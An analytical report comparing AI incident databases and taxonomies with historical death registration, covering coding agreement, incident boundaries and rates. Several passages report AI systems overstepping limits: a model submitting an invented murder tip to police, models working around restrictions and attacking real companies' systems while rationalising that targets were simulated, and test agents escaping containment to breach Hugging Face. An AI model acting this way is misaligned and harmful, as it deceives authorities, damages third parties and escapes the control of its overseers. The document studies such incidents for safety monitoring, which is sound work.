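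Incident 72 in the database is one of the paper's examples. Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The labeller first identifies the system's goal, here plainly translation. The labeller then infers the likely technology from earlier incidents with translation systems and from what specialists know about how such systems work. Finally, the labeller infers the cause of failure from the goal, the technology and the earlier cases. The labeller marks each label "known" or "potential" (meaning probable) and can attach the passage that supports it.

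Labelling an AI incident by the causes assigned to similar past incidents is a little like diagnosing a stranger from what usually kills people of the same age in the same town. The diagnosis may often be right. But if early labellers wrongly blamed narrow training data for translation errors, later labellers who consult their work will tend to repeat the mistake, and the growing number of similar cases will look like confirmation.

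In the first trial of GMF, researchers and engineers with doctorate-level expertise labelled 41 incidents. They marked 51 percent of their labels as only potential, and assigned an average of 3.8 technical causes to each incident, compared with 1.2 goals. Mortality tables count one underlying cause for each death, so the causes add up to the number of deaths. GMF better reflects how many things contribute to a failure, but its labels can't be used for such a table without a rule for choosing one cause per incident.

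The labels vary in how much they explain. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most frequent known cause is "generalization failure" (68 incidents), which means roughly that a system did badly on cases unlike those it had learned from. The most frequent potential cause is "limited dataset" (26 incidents). Outsiders can often see that a system failed on an unfamiliar case, but they have to guess what was in the training data. "Generalization failure" is weak in somewhat the same way as "heart failure" in Abbott's certificates, because it fits many cases and gives an engineer little idea of what to repair. "Misinformation generation hazard", with 36 known incidents, is closer to a symptom than a cause.

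*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Tokyo and Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, takes the medical comparison much further. It proposes 45 AI "disorders" in nine chapters, modeled on the DSM, the diagnostic manual that psychiatrists use. Each disorder has a code, diagnostic criteria, treatments and a prognosis.

The scheme's best idea is to split up "hallucination", a word that researchers use for several different failures. A chatbot may invent a fact because it had too little data on the subject, or because of how it selects its next words. The remedies differ, so separate names would help. In the paper's own sample case, however, ChatGPT had falsely accused a man of murder, and the diagnosis is "hallucination disorder", severity four, because the output mixed a false story with true personal details. This describes the complaint in clinical language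 without identifying which part of the system was at fault.

The paper acknowledges that some disorders do not fully separate symptoms from diagnostic criteria, that language models helped to draft the list, and that no panel of experts has agreed on it. Whether different people would reach the same diagnosis has not yet been tested. The paper defends its approach by citing the history of psychiatry. The DSM's third edition, in 1980, gave explicit criteria for conditions whose causes were mostly unknown, and psychiatrists' diagnoses became more consistent. That is a good argument for defining AI failures by their symptoms, but it does not support the paper's stronger claim that AI systems can have diseases because they resemble the human brain. The classification does not depend on that claim.

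Turri and Dzombak stress how much AI failures differ, but they reach a similar conclusion and do not reject classification. They want databases to record observable features, such as a system's inputs and outputs, in more detail so that analysts can later work out the underlying factors. They take NASA's aviation reporting system as their model.

Their contrast with shared aircraft parts has also become less convincing since 2022, because many products now run on models from a few companies. If a bank's chatbot and a school's tutoring program use the same model, a fault in it can affect both, much as a faulty valve can affect two airlines. The setting still matters, because a false answer about a mortgage does different harm from a false answer about the French Revolution. But a register could record the setting and the fault separately.

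### One AI failure on the 1847 form

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case in October, along with others in which Claude models had acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended.

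Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Claude wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

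An investigator could enter most of this on the committee's form of 1847. The table sets it beside the specimen for Mary Brown.

| Entry on the form | Mary Brown | The Philadelphia tip | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Essex Street, Salem | The tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com | Known |
| Date | 23 May 1846 | 18 July 2026, 11:27 pm | Known |
| Name | Mary E. Brown | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Known |
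| Occupation | Tailoress | Inventing and performing example tasks on web pages | Known |
| Secondary disease | Pneumonia | Submission of a false tip | Known |
| Primary disease | Measles | A gap in the instructions, or poor judgement by the model | A guess |
| Duration of the primary disease | 21 days | Since someone wrote the instructions, or since the model's training | A guess |
| Informant | John Oakes | Anthropic | Known |
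| Certifying doctor | Edwin Foster, present during the illness | Anthropic, which found the case ten weeks later | Known, but not independent |

The entries become guesses at the primary disease. An investigator could blame the instructions for the false murder tip to the police, since one more sentence might have prevented it. But most people would not send such a tip merely because nobody had told them not to, so the model's judgement is also a plausible starting point. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude "appears" to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, a view the company said might change with further analysis. The committee's question about violent deaths, whether they happened by accident or design, therefore has only a provisional answer here too.

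The newer vocabularies do not settle the matter. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. That fits the cases in which Claude got round a limit on data access, but apparently nothing blocked the tip form. Under the scheme of 45 disorders, a coder who noticed the invented sighting might choose "hallucination", while another might choose "over-literal interpretation" because Claude did something that the list of prohibitions happened to leave out.

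Engineers could learn more by repeating the task many times with and without a sentence that forbids submitting forms, and by trying other models on the same page. If the false tips stopped whenever the sentence was included, they would know that it was enough to prevent the failure. They would still have to decide whether to count the case under instructions or under the model's judgement, because the tip required both. Mortality coders face a similar choice when pneumonia follows Parkinson's disease, and a convention settles it. An AI register could adopt its own convention, such as counting a case under the instructions whenever a reasonable change to them would have prevented the harm. Some people would object that this understates the model's part in the harm, but a second field could record the contributing cause, and the totals would be comparable as long as everyone followed the same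 rule.

Under the 1847 rules, a careful doctor would record the false tip and leave out its cause until somebody had "distinctly ascertained" it. The record would still be useful, because if ten companies reported that their models had submitted false statements through official forms, website owners and regulators would know what to guard against before anyone had explained the behaviour.

### Unknown causes and changing causes

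Investigation can improve on a guess about why an AI system failed, though it doesn't always identify a single cause. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. The company at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation.

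By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation. Its researchers reran the models from points within the incidents and altered the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, continued the attack even when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had shown recklessness and "biased reasoning", which meant interpreting the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. They looked for the origin of the bias in the models' training but could not find a single root cause.

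A register entry would have needed amending within six weeks. Death registers have long allowed such corrections, for example when an autopsy overturns the first opinion, so an unknown cause is no reason to refuse a report. The initial entry could be marked, for example, as "suspected", and the company could be required to update it. The September revision is also a reason not to rely on a model's own account of why it acted, which was the main basis for the July explanation.

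Another problem is that causes can disappear. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about how far such simulations predict real-world behaviour, but the difference shows how fast the frequency of a failure can change from one model to the next. Typhoid was caused by essentially the same bacterium in 1892 as in 1842, so half a century of records concerned the same cause. An explanation of why Mythos 5 misread its surroundings, by contrast, may be of little use once nobody runs Mythos 5.

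The name of a behaviour can outlast the explanation for it. Anthropic had already observed biased reasoning in other models, and could compare its frequency across several generations because the term did not refer to the workings of any one model. If Anthropic had named the failure after a particular flaw in Mythos 5's training, it would have needed a new name for each model and could not have seen the behaviour becoming less common.

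External causes of death are therefore a better precedent for AI than infectious diseases. Railways were still new in America when the committee offered "killed on rail-road" as a model entry, and engineers later redesigned the locomotives, brakes and signals many times. The entry remained meaningful because it described the event and not the machinery. In the tenth revision of the ICD, code V03 covers a pedestrian injured in a collision with a car, pick-up truck or van, whatever the make. An investigator who suspects a particular make has to look for it in other records.

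An AI register could have a stable term for the event, such as "false statement submitted to an authority", and put the model and its version in a separate field. People would need the term to follow the problem from one model to the next, and the version to tell whether a new model had fixed it. The OECD's reporting framework makes the system's name optional, which is a serious weakness here. Even a name may not be enough, because a company can retrain a system or alter its data without renaming it. Turri and Dzombak therefore want databases to log such changes and to cover a longer period than an accident report normally would.

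New kinds of failure will still force revisions, probably much more often than every ten years. A list from 2020 would have had little use for an entry on AI agents that submit forms. Each revision will make some figures incomparable with earlier ones, but adjusting for this should take far less work than it did in 1999. A registrar could use language models like those MIT uses to label incidents to code a few thousand old reports under both the old and new lists, then publish comparability ratios with each revision. If 200 of those reports counted as hallucination under the old list and 140 under the new one, the ratio would be 0.70, and readers could multiply earlier totals by it. Errors in the models' labels would make the adjusted totals less accurate.

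## Whether incidents can be counted and coded alike

Multiplying an old total by a comparability ratio makes sense only if both totals count the same kind of thing. Death totals do, because each person dies once, on one day, and the fact is rarely in doubt. If a ferry sinks and 50 passengers drown, the registrar makes 50 entries and doesn't have to decide whether the sinking was one accident or two.

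Unlike deaths, AI failures have no natural unit. A faulty translation program may produce the same insulting translation for thousands of people, a single event may lead to dozens of news reports, and harm may build up for years without a clear beginning. Somebody has to decide where one incident stops and the next begins and then label each one, and two careful people may disagree on both decisions.

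### Where one incident ends

One of the hardest cases for the AIID's editors was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. The end of the harm is just as hard to date, since many children went into foster care. The AIID has one entry for the whole affair, whereas a registrar who counted victims would have made one for each family.

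Repeated failures cause a similar problem. The AIID has separate entries for some Tesla crashes, but Incident 711 covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal ones, because press reports often give too little detail to tell such crashes apart. In other cases the editors can't identify a victim. Incident 348 concerns YouTube recommendations that allegedly showed election fraud content mostly to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any individual viewer was harmed, but the editors recorded the case as a possible harm to society.

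The editors call a distinct incident a "variant" if it involves the same system as a known one, with much the same causes and harm. Suppose a translation program insults a user and three newspapers cover it. The AIID would have one incident with three reports. If the program insults a second user in the same way, that is a variant, which the site groups under the first incident. If a researcher finds that the program would also insult speakers of another language, but nobody has yet used it in that language, that is an issue. A program that fails 10,000 people in the same way could therefore count as only one incident. This suits engineers, who need to hear about a fault only once, but it measures harm poorly.

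The number of reports is no better a measure of harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with one to 58 reports each. Incidents with more reports drew more interest from journalists but did not necessarily hurt more people.

Coders also need rules for dating incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event, or failing that the date of the first harm, then the date of a court filing or first report, and the publication date only as a last resort. The labelling questions of the Georgetown centre CSET, listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, likewise cover the earliest date and whether the coder estimated it. Under these rules, software that wrongly refused benefits from 2021 to 2026 would count entirely in 2021, and the total for 2021 would rise five years later.

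Whether an event counts as a near miss depends on what prevented the harm. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who used a cloned voice, Atherton and McGregor count a near miss. If a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down, they usually don't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. An editor who has only a short news story may not know what prevented the harm.

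The newest version of the guide also allows a campaign to have its own entry alongside entries for its parts. The AIID has one incident on Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine and another on a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, in a Russian disinformation campaign. Readers may well want to find both, but anyone who adds up the entries risks counting the deepfake twice.

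### The same events in other collections

Other collections draw the boundaries of an incident differently. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AIID with the OECD's monitor. Journalists often return to a story months or years later, after the monitor's four-day window has closed, so one incident can become several entries. The monitor also picks up trend stories that describe many cases at once. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases after removing trend stories and duplicates. Suicides linked to chatbots attract unusually heavy coverage, so other topics probably have fewer repeats.

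A much larger collection shows how much the number of incidents depends on the rule for merging reports. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort 264,776 news reports, mostly in English and Chinese, into incidents. The software first judged whether two reports described the same event. In an early experiment, if report A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This rule merged more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. The researchers then required every report in an incident to match every other, and got 54,386 incidents.

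The stricter rule, by contrast, counts too many incidents. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 351 incidents whose boundaries human editors had already set, and the software produced 476, or 36 percent too many. If it overcounted the whole collection by the same proportion, the true number of incidents would be nearer 40,000.

Legal and official definitions do not settle what counts as one incident. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", so the Dutch scandal could be one incident or thousands. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. CSET's narrower test requires an entity that experienced harm and a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour.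 According to the AI Incident Database, some of its own incidents fail that test.

### Many agents, one break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The AI Incident Database lists all of this as one incident, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports. The editor inferred the date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account of the intrusion.

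Counting other units gives very different numbers. One of the 12 reports, a technical reconstruction, describes a swarm of 700 agents, whereas the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) describes a single agent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log. OpenAI later disclosed that the attack had also reached four accounts on four other services, and eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) treats these as part of the same incident.

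Counting incidents by the number of agents would be a mistake, because OpenAI could have run the test with 70 agents or 7,000, and an operator can copy an agent in seconds. These agents also coordinated, and many actors together can cause a single loss, as when 700 rioters burn down one shop.

Counting victims is closer to death registration. The AIID's entry names two harmed parties, Hugging Face and OpenAI. Adding the owners of the four other accounts could bring the total to six. California's law might not require a report, because nobody died or was injured. The only category that could apply covers models that deceive their developer, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test falls under its exception for tests that provoke deception.

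An AI register could count incidents in more than one unit, as road safety agencies do when they publish both the number of crashes and the number of people killed. It would record the break-in as one episode, with separate fields for the parties harmed, the services reached and the agents involved. These fields would also help with a later AIID entry, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances. The AIID counts this as one incident, as it does the break-in, so a simple total gives the two episodes equal weight.

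### Measuring agreement

Once an incident's boundaries are set, coders label it. To test whether they label consistently, two people can label the same incidents separately and measure how often they agree. But agreement can be high by chance if most incidents belong to one category, for example if two coders sort 100 incidents into accidental or deliberate and most are accidental. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

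| | Coder B: accidental | Coder B: deliberate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: accidental | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Coder A: deliberate | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The coders agree on 90 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each calls 90 percent of incidents accidental, so if they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

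κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

By a common convention, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 indicates substantial agreement, and anything higher is almost perfect. The kappa for the coders in the table is well below 0.61, even though they agreed nine times out of ten. They agreed that five incidents were deliberate but disagreed about ten others.

### How accurate death certificates are

The coding of AI incidents should be compared with death certification as doctors practise it, including their mistakes. *Accuracy of Death Certificates for Coding Coronary Heart Disease as the Cause of Death* (Lloyd-Jones, Martin and colleagues, 1998) examined 2,683 deaths among participants in a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts. A panel of three doctors reviewed the evidence on each death and decided the cause. The certificates attributed 942 deaths to coronary heart disease, while the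 panel attributed 758 to it.

The certificates listed coronary disease for 84 percent of the deaths the panel attributed to it, but the panel attributed about a third of the certificates' coronary deaths to something else or could not explain them. For people who died at 85 or older, the certificates recorded more than twice as many coronary deaths as the panel did. These figures give a kappa of about 0.63. Doctors unsure why an old person had died seem often to have written down heart disease, much as the doctors Abbott complained about in 1892 wrote "heart failure".

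Comparisons of doctors' diagnoses with autopsy findings give similar results. *Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis and the value of post mortem histology* (Roulson, Benbow and Hasleton, 2005) reviewed such comparisons and concluded that at least a third of death certificates are probably wrong. The share may be lower for deaths in general, because doctors are more likely to ask for an autopsy when a case puzzles them.

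Many death certificates also give causes too vague to use. *Counting the dead and what they died from* (Mathers and colleagues, 2005) found only 23 countries that registered more than 90 percent of deaths, used a recent version of the international classification and assigned fewer than 10 percent of deaths to ill-defined causes. Health officials still rely on mortality tables, partly because an error that stays about the same from year to year has little effect on a trend.

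### How well people agree on AI incidents

For CSET's labels in the AIID, two annotators classified every incident separately, colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. There seems to be no published kappa for the results. Paeth and colleagues say only that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators, but that some remained, partly because annotators brought their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

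The number of times CSET's annotators chose "unclear" or "unknown" gives some idea of where the difficulty lies. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page has these figures for an early set of 100 incidents:

| Question | Unclear or unknown |
|---|---|
| Did anyone die? | 0 |
| What kind of physical system, if any, was the AI part of? | 2 |
| How severe was the harm? | 16 |
| What kind of failure in the AI system caused it? | 22 |
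| Was it deliberate or accidental? | 24 |
| Was there actual harm, or a near miss? | 44 |

The zero for deaths is partly due to a rule that annotators answer "no" if there was no evidence of a death. Still, annotators had far more trouble with cause and intent than with plainer facts. The cause was unclear in 22 percent of incidents, which is slightly worse than in Massachusetts's first returns, where 16.8 percent of deaths outside Boston had no stated cause. A death register has no equivalent to the 44 incidents in which annotators could not tell whether harm had occurred.

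Studies that report kappa mostly find substantial agreement, but several have weaknesses that probably make their figures too high. For RiskNet, pairs of experts labelled 2,285 incidents by risk level, kind of risk, intent and other categories, and reached a kappa of 0.74. A language model had labelled the incidents first, and two people who start from the same suggestion are more likely to agree.

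*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement (kappa = 1.00) on its six classes of failure, but the test used one outside annotator and only 20 incidents. Two coders who agree on 90 percent of cases in the long run would still agree on all 20 about one time in eight. The annotator noticed that some cases fitted two classes. For example, when a chatbot invents a legal citation, the mechanism is hallucination but the consequence is legal liability. A larger team would need a rule for such cases, like the rules mortality coders use to pick one underlying cause of death.

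Mengesha and colleagues had three people judge whether incidents matched a question about injuries from driverless vehicles, and four do the same for a question about chatbots. The average kappa between people was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. They agreed better on whether the harmful event had occurred (0.80 and 0.87) than on whether the right kind of person or system was involved (0.67 and 0.51). Although the questions were narrow and had written definitions, agreement was no better than between death certificates and the Framingham panel.

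### Language models as coders

The collections are so large that some coding has to be automatic, and language models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the test by Mengesha and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, had an average kappa of 0.69 with the human coders on vehicles and 0.81 on chatbots. Both figures were higher than those for agreement between the human coders, but there were too few coders for the differences to mean much. In one pairing, the model and the human coder agreed perfectly, which made the researchers suspect that the coder had seen the model's labels.

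*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorted responses to AI incidents, such as investigations and product changes, into 32 categories. The two annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, and the model agreed with them at 0.84 and 0.88. Agreement on some categories was very poor, well below the average. For measures against conflicts of interest, the annotators' kappa was only 0.17, so a count of that category would be almost useless.

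A high score can also come from testing a model on the cases used to improve it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) examined which work tasks were involved in 100 incidents. Agreement between two researchers was 0.89. The model's agreement with their agreed answers was 0.76 at first, then 0.97 after the researchers refined its instructions and ran it again on the same 100 incidents. The 0.76 is probably the better guide to how the model would do on new incidents.

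The main results compare as follows, with the Framingham certificates as a yardstick.

| Source | What the coders judged | Between people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd-Jones and colleagues | Coronary disease as the cause of death | 0.63 | – |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Injuries from driverless vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Harm involving chatbots | 0.68 | 0.81 |
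| Zhang and colleagues | Several labels per incident | 0.74 | – |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Type of response | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Work tasks involved | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 |

The comparison in this table favors AI incident coding, which appears to do as well as death certification or better. The Framingham panel weighed the evidence afresh and could show that a certificate was wrong. Two people who code an AI incident usually read the same news stories, so if the journalist misunderstood what happened, they will agree on the wrong answer. Hardly any AI incidents get the equivalent of an autopsy. Anthropic did investigate its own models' attacks this way, and the investigation overturned the company's first explanation within weeks.

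Researchers have also begun to apply more than one taxonomy to the same incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify AIID incidents under both MIT's taxonomy of risks and one from Google DeepMind. The model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes random errors but not errors the model makes every time.

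A vote among different models is a somewhat better safeguard. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models each assign 6,639 incidents to one of 20 security categories or to none, and used their agreement as a measure of confidence. A register could publish this measure with every code so that readers could exclude doubtful cases. The models may still share some errors, since developers train them on much of the same text.

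### Which labels to trust

Coders do best at identifying the broad kind of harm, and finer categories are much harder. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), researchers sorted 300 harms from news stories into seven areas, such as misinformation and privacy, and had GPT-4o do the same. GPT-4o scored 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed cases. The model that labelled all of RiskNet scored 0.61 on seven broad areas of risk and 0.37 on 25 narrower ones. These scores are averages that give rare and common categories equal weight.

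There is less evidence on how well annotators agree about sector, because none of these studies reports a separate kappa for it. Annotators should find it easy to tell a hospital from a bank, and the good agreement on work tasks suggests that they do.

Severity is less reliable than either. RiskNet's model matched the experts on a four-grade risk level only 54 percent of the time. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes an early version of the system behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of its severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's, with more disagreement on harms such as rights violations than on harms measured in numbers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now reports that the system agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is encouraging, but two experts may not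 agree very well on severity.

RiskNet's model agreed with the experts about intent on 78 percent of incidents, but its F1 score was only 0.54, which suggests that it did badly on the less common answers. The gap was wider for whether harm came before or after a system's release, with 94 percent agreement and an F1 of 0.34. Nearly all recorded incidents come after release, so a coder who always gave that answer would look very accurate.

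Cause is hard to code from news reports, but not when coders have better evidence. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 failures in services that run AI models. Engineers sorted them into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operational failures. When they relabelled 31 of them, the new labels closely matched the old ones (kappa 0.89). These were technical faults in a single kind of service, so coders would probably agree less about why a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager.

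Even so, the engineers' result suggests that much of the difficulty in coding causes comes from missing evidence. The people with the evidence usually work for the company at fault, which has a reason to choose the least embarrassing code. An AI company could supply its logs and an account of what happened, then leave the code to an independent office, just as doctors report a death and leave its coding to others. The office could have two people code a random sample of cases each year and publish the kappa for every field.

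## Whether incident counts can be turned into rates

Even if an office coded every incident report correctly, it would still have only a count. That count can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because more of the harm is reported.

Some researchers would therefore estimate the risk from incomplete incident records, as epidemiologists do with disease reports. Health officials never hear of every case of flu, because many patients stay at home and doctors test only some of the others. Officials can still judge whether an outbreak is growing if they know roughly how many people live in an area and how reporting there works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on figures they knew were incomplete. On this view, it would be a mistake to wait for a complete register of AI failures.

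People already draw conclusions from the partial record. Early in 2026 Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story on deepfake fraud with "study finds" in its headline. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, including McGregor, 2026) cites the episode as a reason to find a sounder way of making such statements.

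### Why death registration needed a census

Smallpox killed 198 people in Boston in 1792. According to Shattuck's *The Vital Statistics of Boston*, 165 of them were among the 9,152 people who had been inoculated, which meant deliberately infected in the hope of a milder illness. The other 33 were among the 232 who had caught the disease naturally. The death rate was therefore 18 per 1,000 for inoculation and 142 per 1,000 for natural infection, although the death counts alone make inoculation look five times as deadly.

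In 1841 Shattuck published tables of deaths in Boston. He wrote that readers needed to know the population to understand them, so he listed each year's deaths beside an estimate of the number of inhabitants. Average deaths per year rose 79 percent, from 813 in 1811–1820 to 1,457 in 1831–1839. But the share of the population that died each year rose only from 2.09 to 2.14 percent, because the population had grown almost as fast as the number of deaths.

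In the same year, Gutman recounts, the Massachusetts Medical Society gave up the idea of using its members' own records, partly because it had no population figure to go with them. Suppose 20 doctors reported 40 deaths from consumption. That would be 8 per 1,000 if they served 5,000 people, but 2 per 1,000 if they served 20,000. The AI Incident Database has the same problem, because its contributors report incidents they read about, and their reading does not cover any known number of systems or users.

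Shattuck's committee of 1849 had both of the numbers needed for a death rate. In the Massachusetts Legislature's *Report of the Joint Special Committee of the Legislature of Massachusetts*, it gave 15,719 recorded deaths for the year to spring 1848, including those in Boston's own books, and put the state's population at 900,000:

15,719 ÷ 900,000 ≈ 17.5 per 1,000

Adding the 2,280 deaths that the committee thought had escaped registration gives:

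(15,719 + 2,280) ÷ 900,000 ≈ 20 per 1,000

Without Boston's books, the state's register would have given 11,346 deaths and a rate of 12.6 per 1,000. The committee's population figure was also an estimate, but a much better one. The federal census counted 994,514 people in 1850, and the growth since 1840 implies about 920,000 at the time of the committee's figures, so the committee's estimate was about 2 percent too low.

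The committee wanted a better registration law in time for that census, since the next chance to combine registration with a census would come ten years later. It also objected to the life tables that Massachusetts courts used to value estates. Their author had built them from deaths alone, which the committee called "notoriously incorrect". A town full of young families has many children and few old people, so the average age at death is low even if the town is healthy.

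Shattuck's committee made much the same mistake a page later. The average age at death was 12½ in Boston's Catholic burials and 37½ in rural Franklin County, and the committee concluded that mortality was 200 percent greater among the Catholics. Many of Boston's Catholics were young Irish immigrants with small children, so some of the difference probably came from the ages of the living. The committee's comparison of months was sounder. In Boston, 10.74 percent of deaths in the 1830s fell in September and 6.46 percent in June. The population was nearly the same in both months, so the counts were enough to show that September was deadlier. Incident counts for AI systems can seldom be compared this way, because few systems have such steady use.

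### How reports can double while risk falls

A count of reported harms is the product of three things:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm is reported

For Massachusetts in 1847–48, the committee's figures give a population of 900,000, a death rate of 2.0% and a recorded share of deaths of 87.3%, which multiply to about 15,700 recorded deaths. The equivalent three figures for an imaginary chatbot could move in different directions.

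| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 200 |
| Share of harms reported | 5% | 10% |
| Reports | 10 | 20 |
| Reports per million conversations | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose the number of conversations with an AI system doubles, the risk of harm in each conversation halves, and the share of harms reported rises from 5 to 10 percent. The number of reports then doubles. Dividing reports by conversations removes the effect of wider use, but the resulting rate is flat and hides the fall in risk. To detect that fall, a regulator would also need to know that the share of harms reported had doubled.

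The share of AI harms that reach an incident database is hard to estimate because cases can be lost at any of the six steps that Mengesha and colleagues describe. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If 70 percent of cases survived each step, only 12 percent would reach the database. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American teenager may pass all six steps easily, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may harm thousands without anyone noticing.

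Mengesha and colleagues point out that a trend can still be accurate despite this problem. If the database records 5 percent of harms in both years, the 5 percent cancels out when one year's rate is divided by the other's. In the example, the chatbot would then have ten reports each year from twice as many conversations, which would show that the risk had halved. This is a good reason to prefer trends to absolute figures, but only if the share of harms reported stays about the same. Press interest in AI varies, and an editor's decision to search Kosovo's newspapers can change the share within weeks.

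Epidemiologists sometimes estimate missing cases by comparing two independent lists. If one list has 100 cases, the other has 80, and 40 appear on both, then the second list includes 40 percent of the first. It probably includes about 40 percent of all cases too, which would make 200 in total. The AIID and the OECD's monitor aren't independent, because both depend on the press. A case in one is more likely to appear in the other, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. It would be better to compare either one with a list from hospitals or insurers.

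### A test on driverless cars

California's reporting rules for driverless cars allow a direct test of how much can be learned from incident records. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their total autonomous miles once a year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues used the collision reports as a benchmark for the AIID's 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025.

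The researchers borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic control. A type of AI harm may have no known cases, be rare, or be expanding rapidly. It may then become endemic, persisting at a steady level with or without effective measures against it, and may finally become rare because the measures work. Their software corrected each month's incident count for late reports, then assigned the month a phase based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. They applied the same rules to the collision reports.

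The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3 percent of the months that both covered, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

The phases in the AIID and the California collision data showed almost no agreement beyond chance. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California had collisions in every month. But even in the other 39 months, the phases matched only 13 times.

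The worst mismatch came after October 2023, when Cruise suspended its driverless cars because one had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the AIID rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the press coverage. A regulator relying on the database would have thought the suspension had made things worse.

The researchers then used their knowledge of the industry to analyze the same incidents. They excluded the Tesla cases, because a human was supposed to be supervising the car, and a few cases from small trials outside California. They also assumed that a company seldom makes its cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on the number of miles driven. From the reports, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and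 its withdrawal in October 2023. They say two of these match important breaks in the statistical series.

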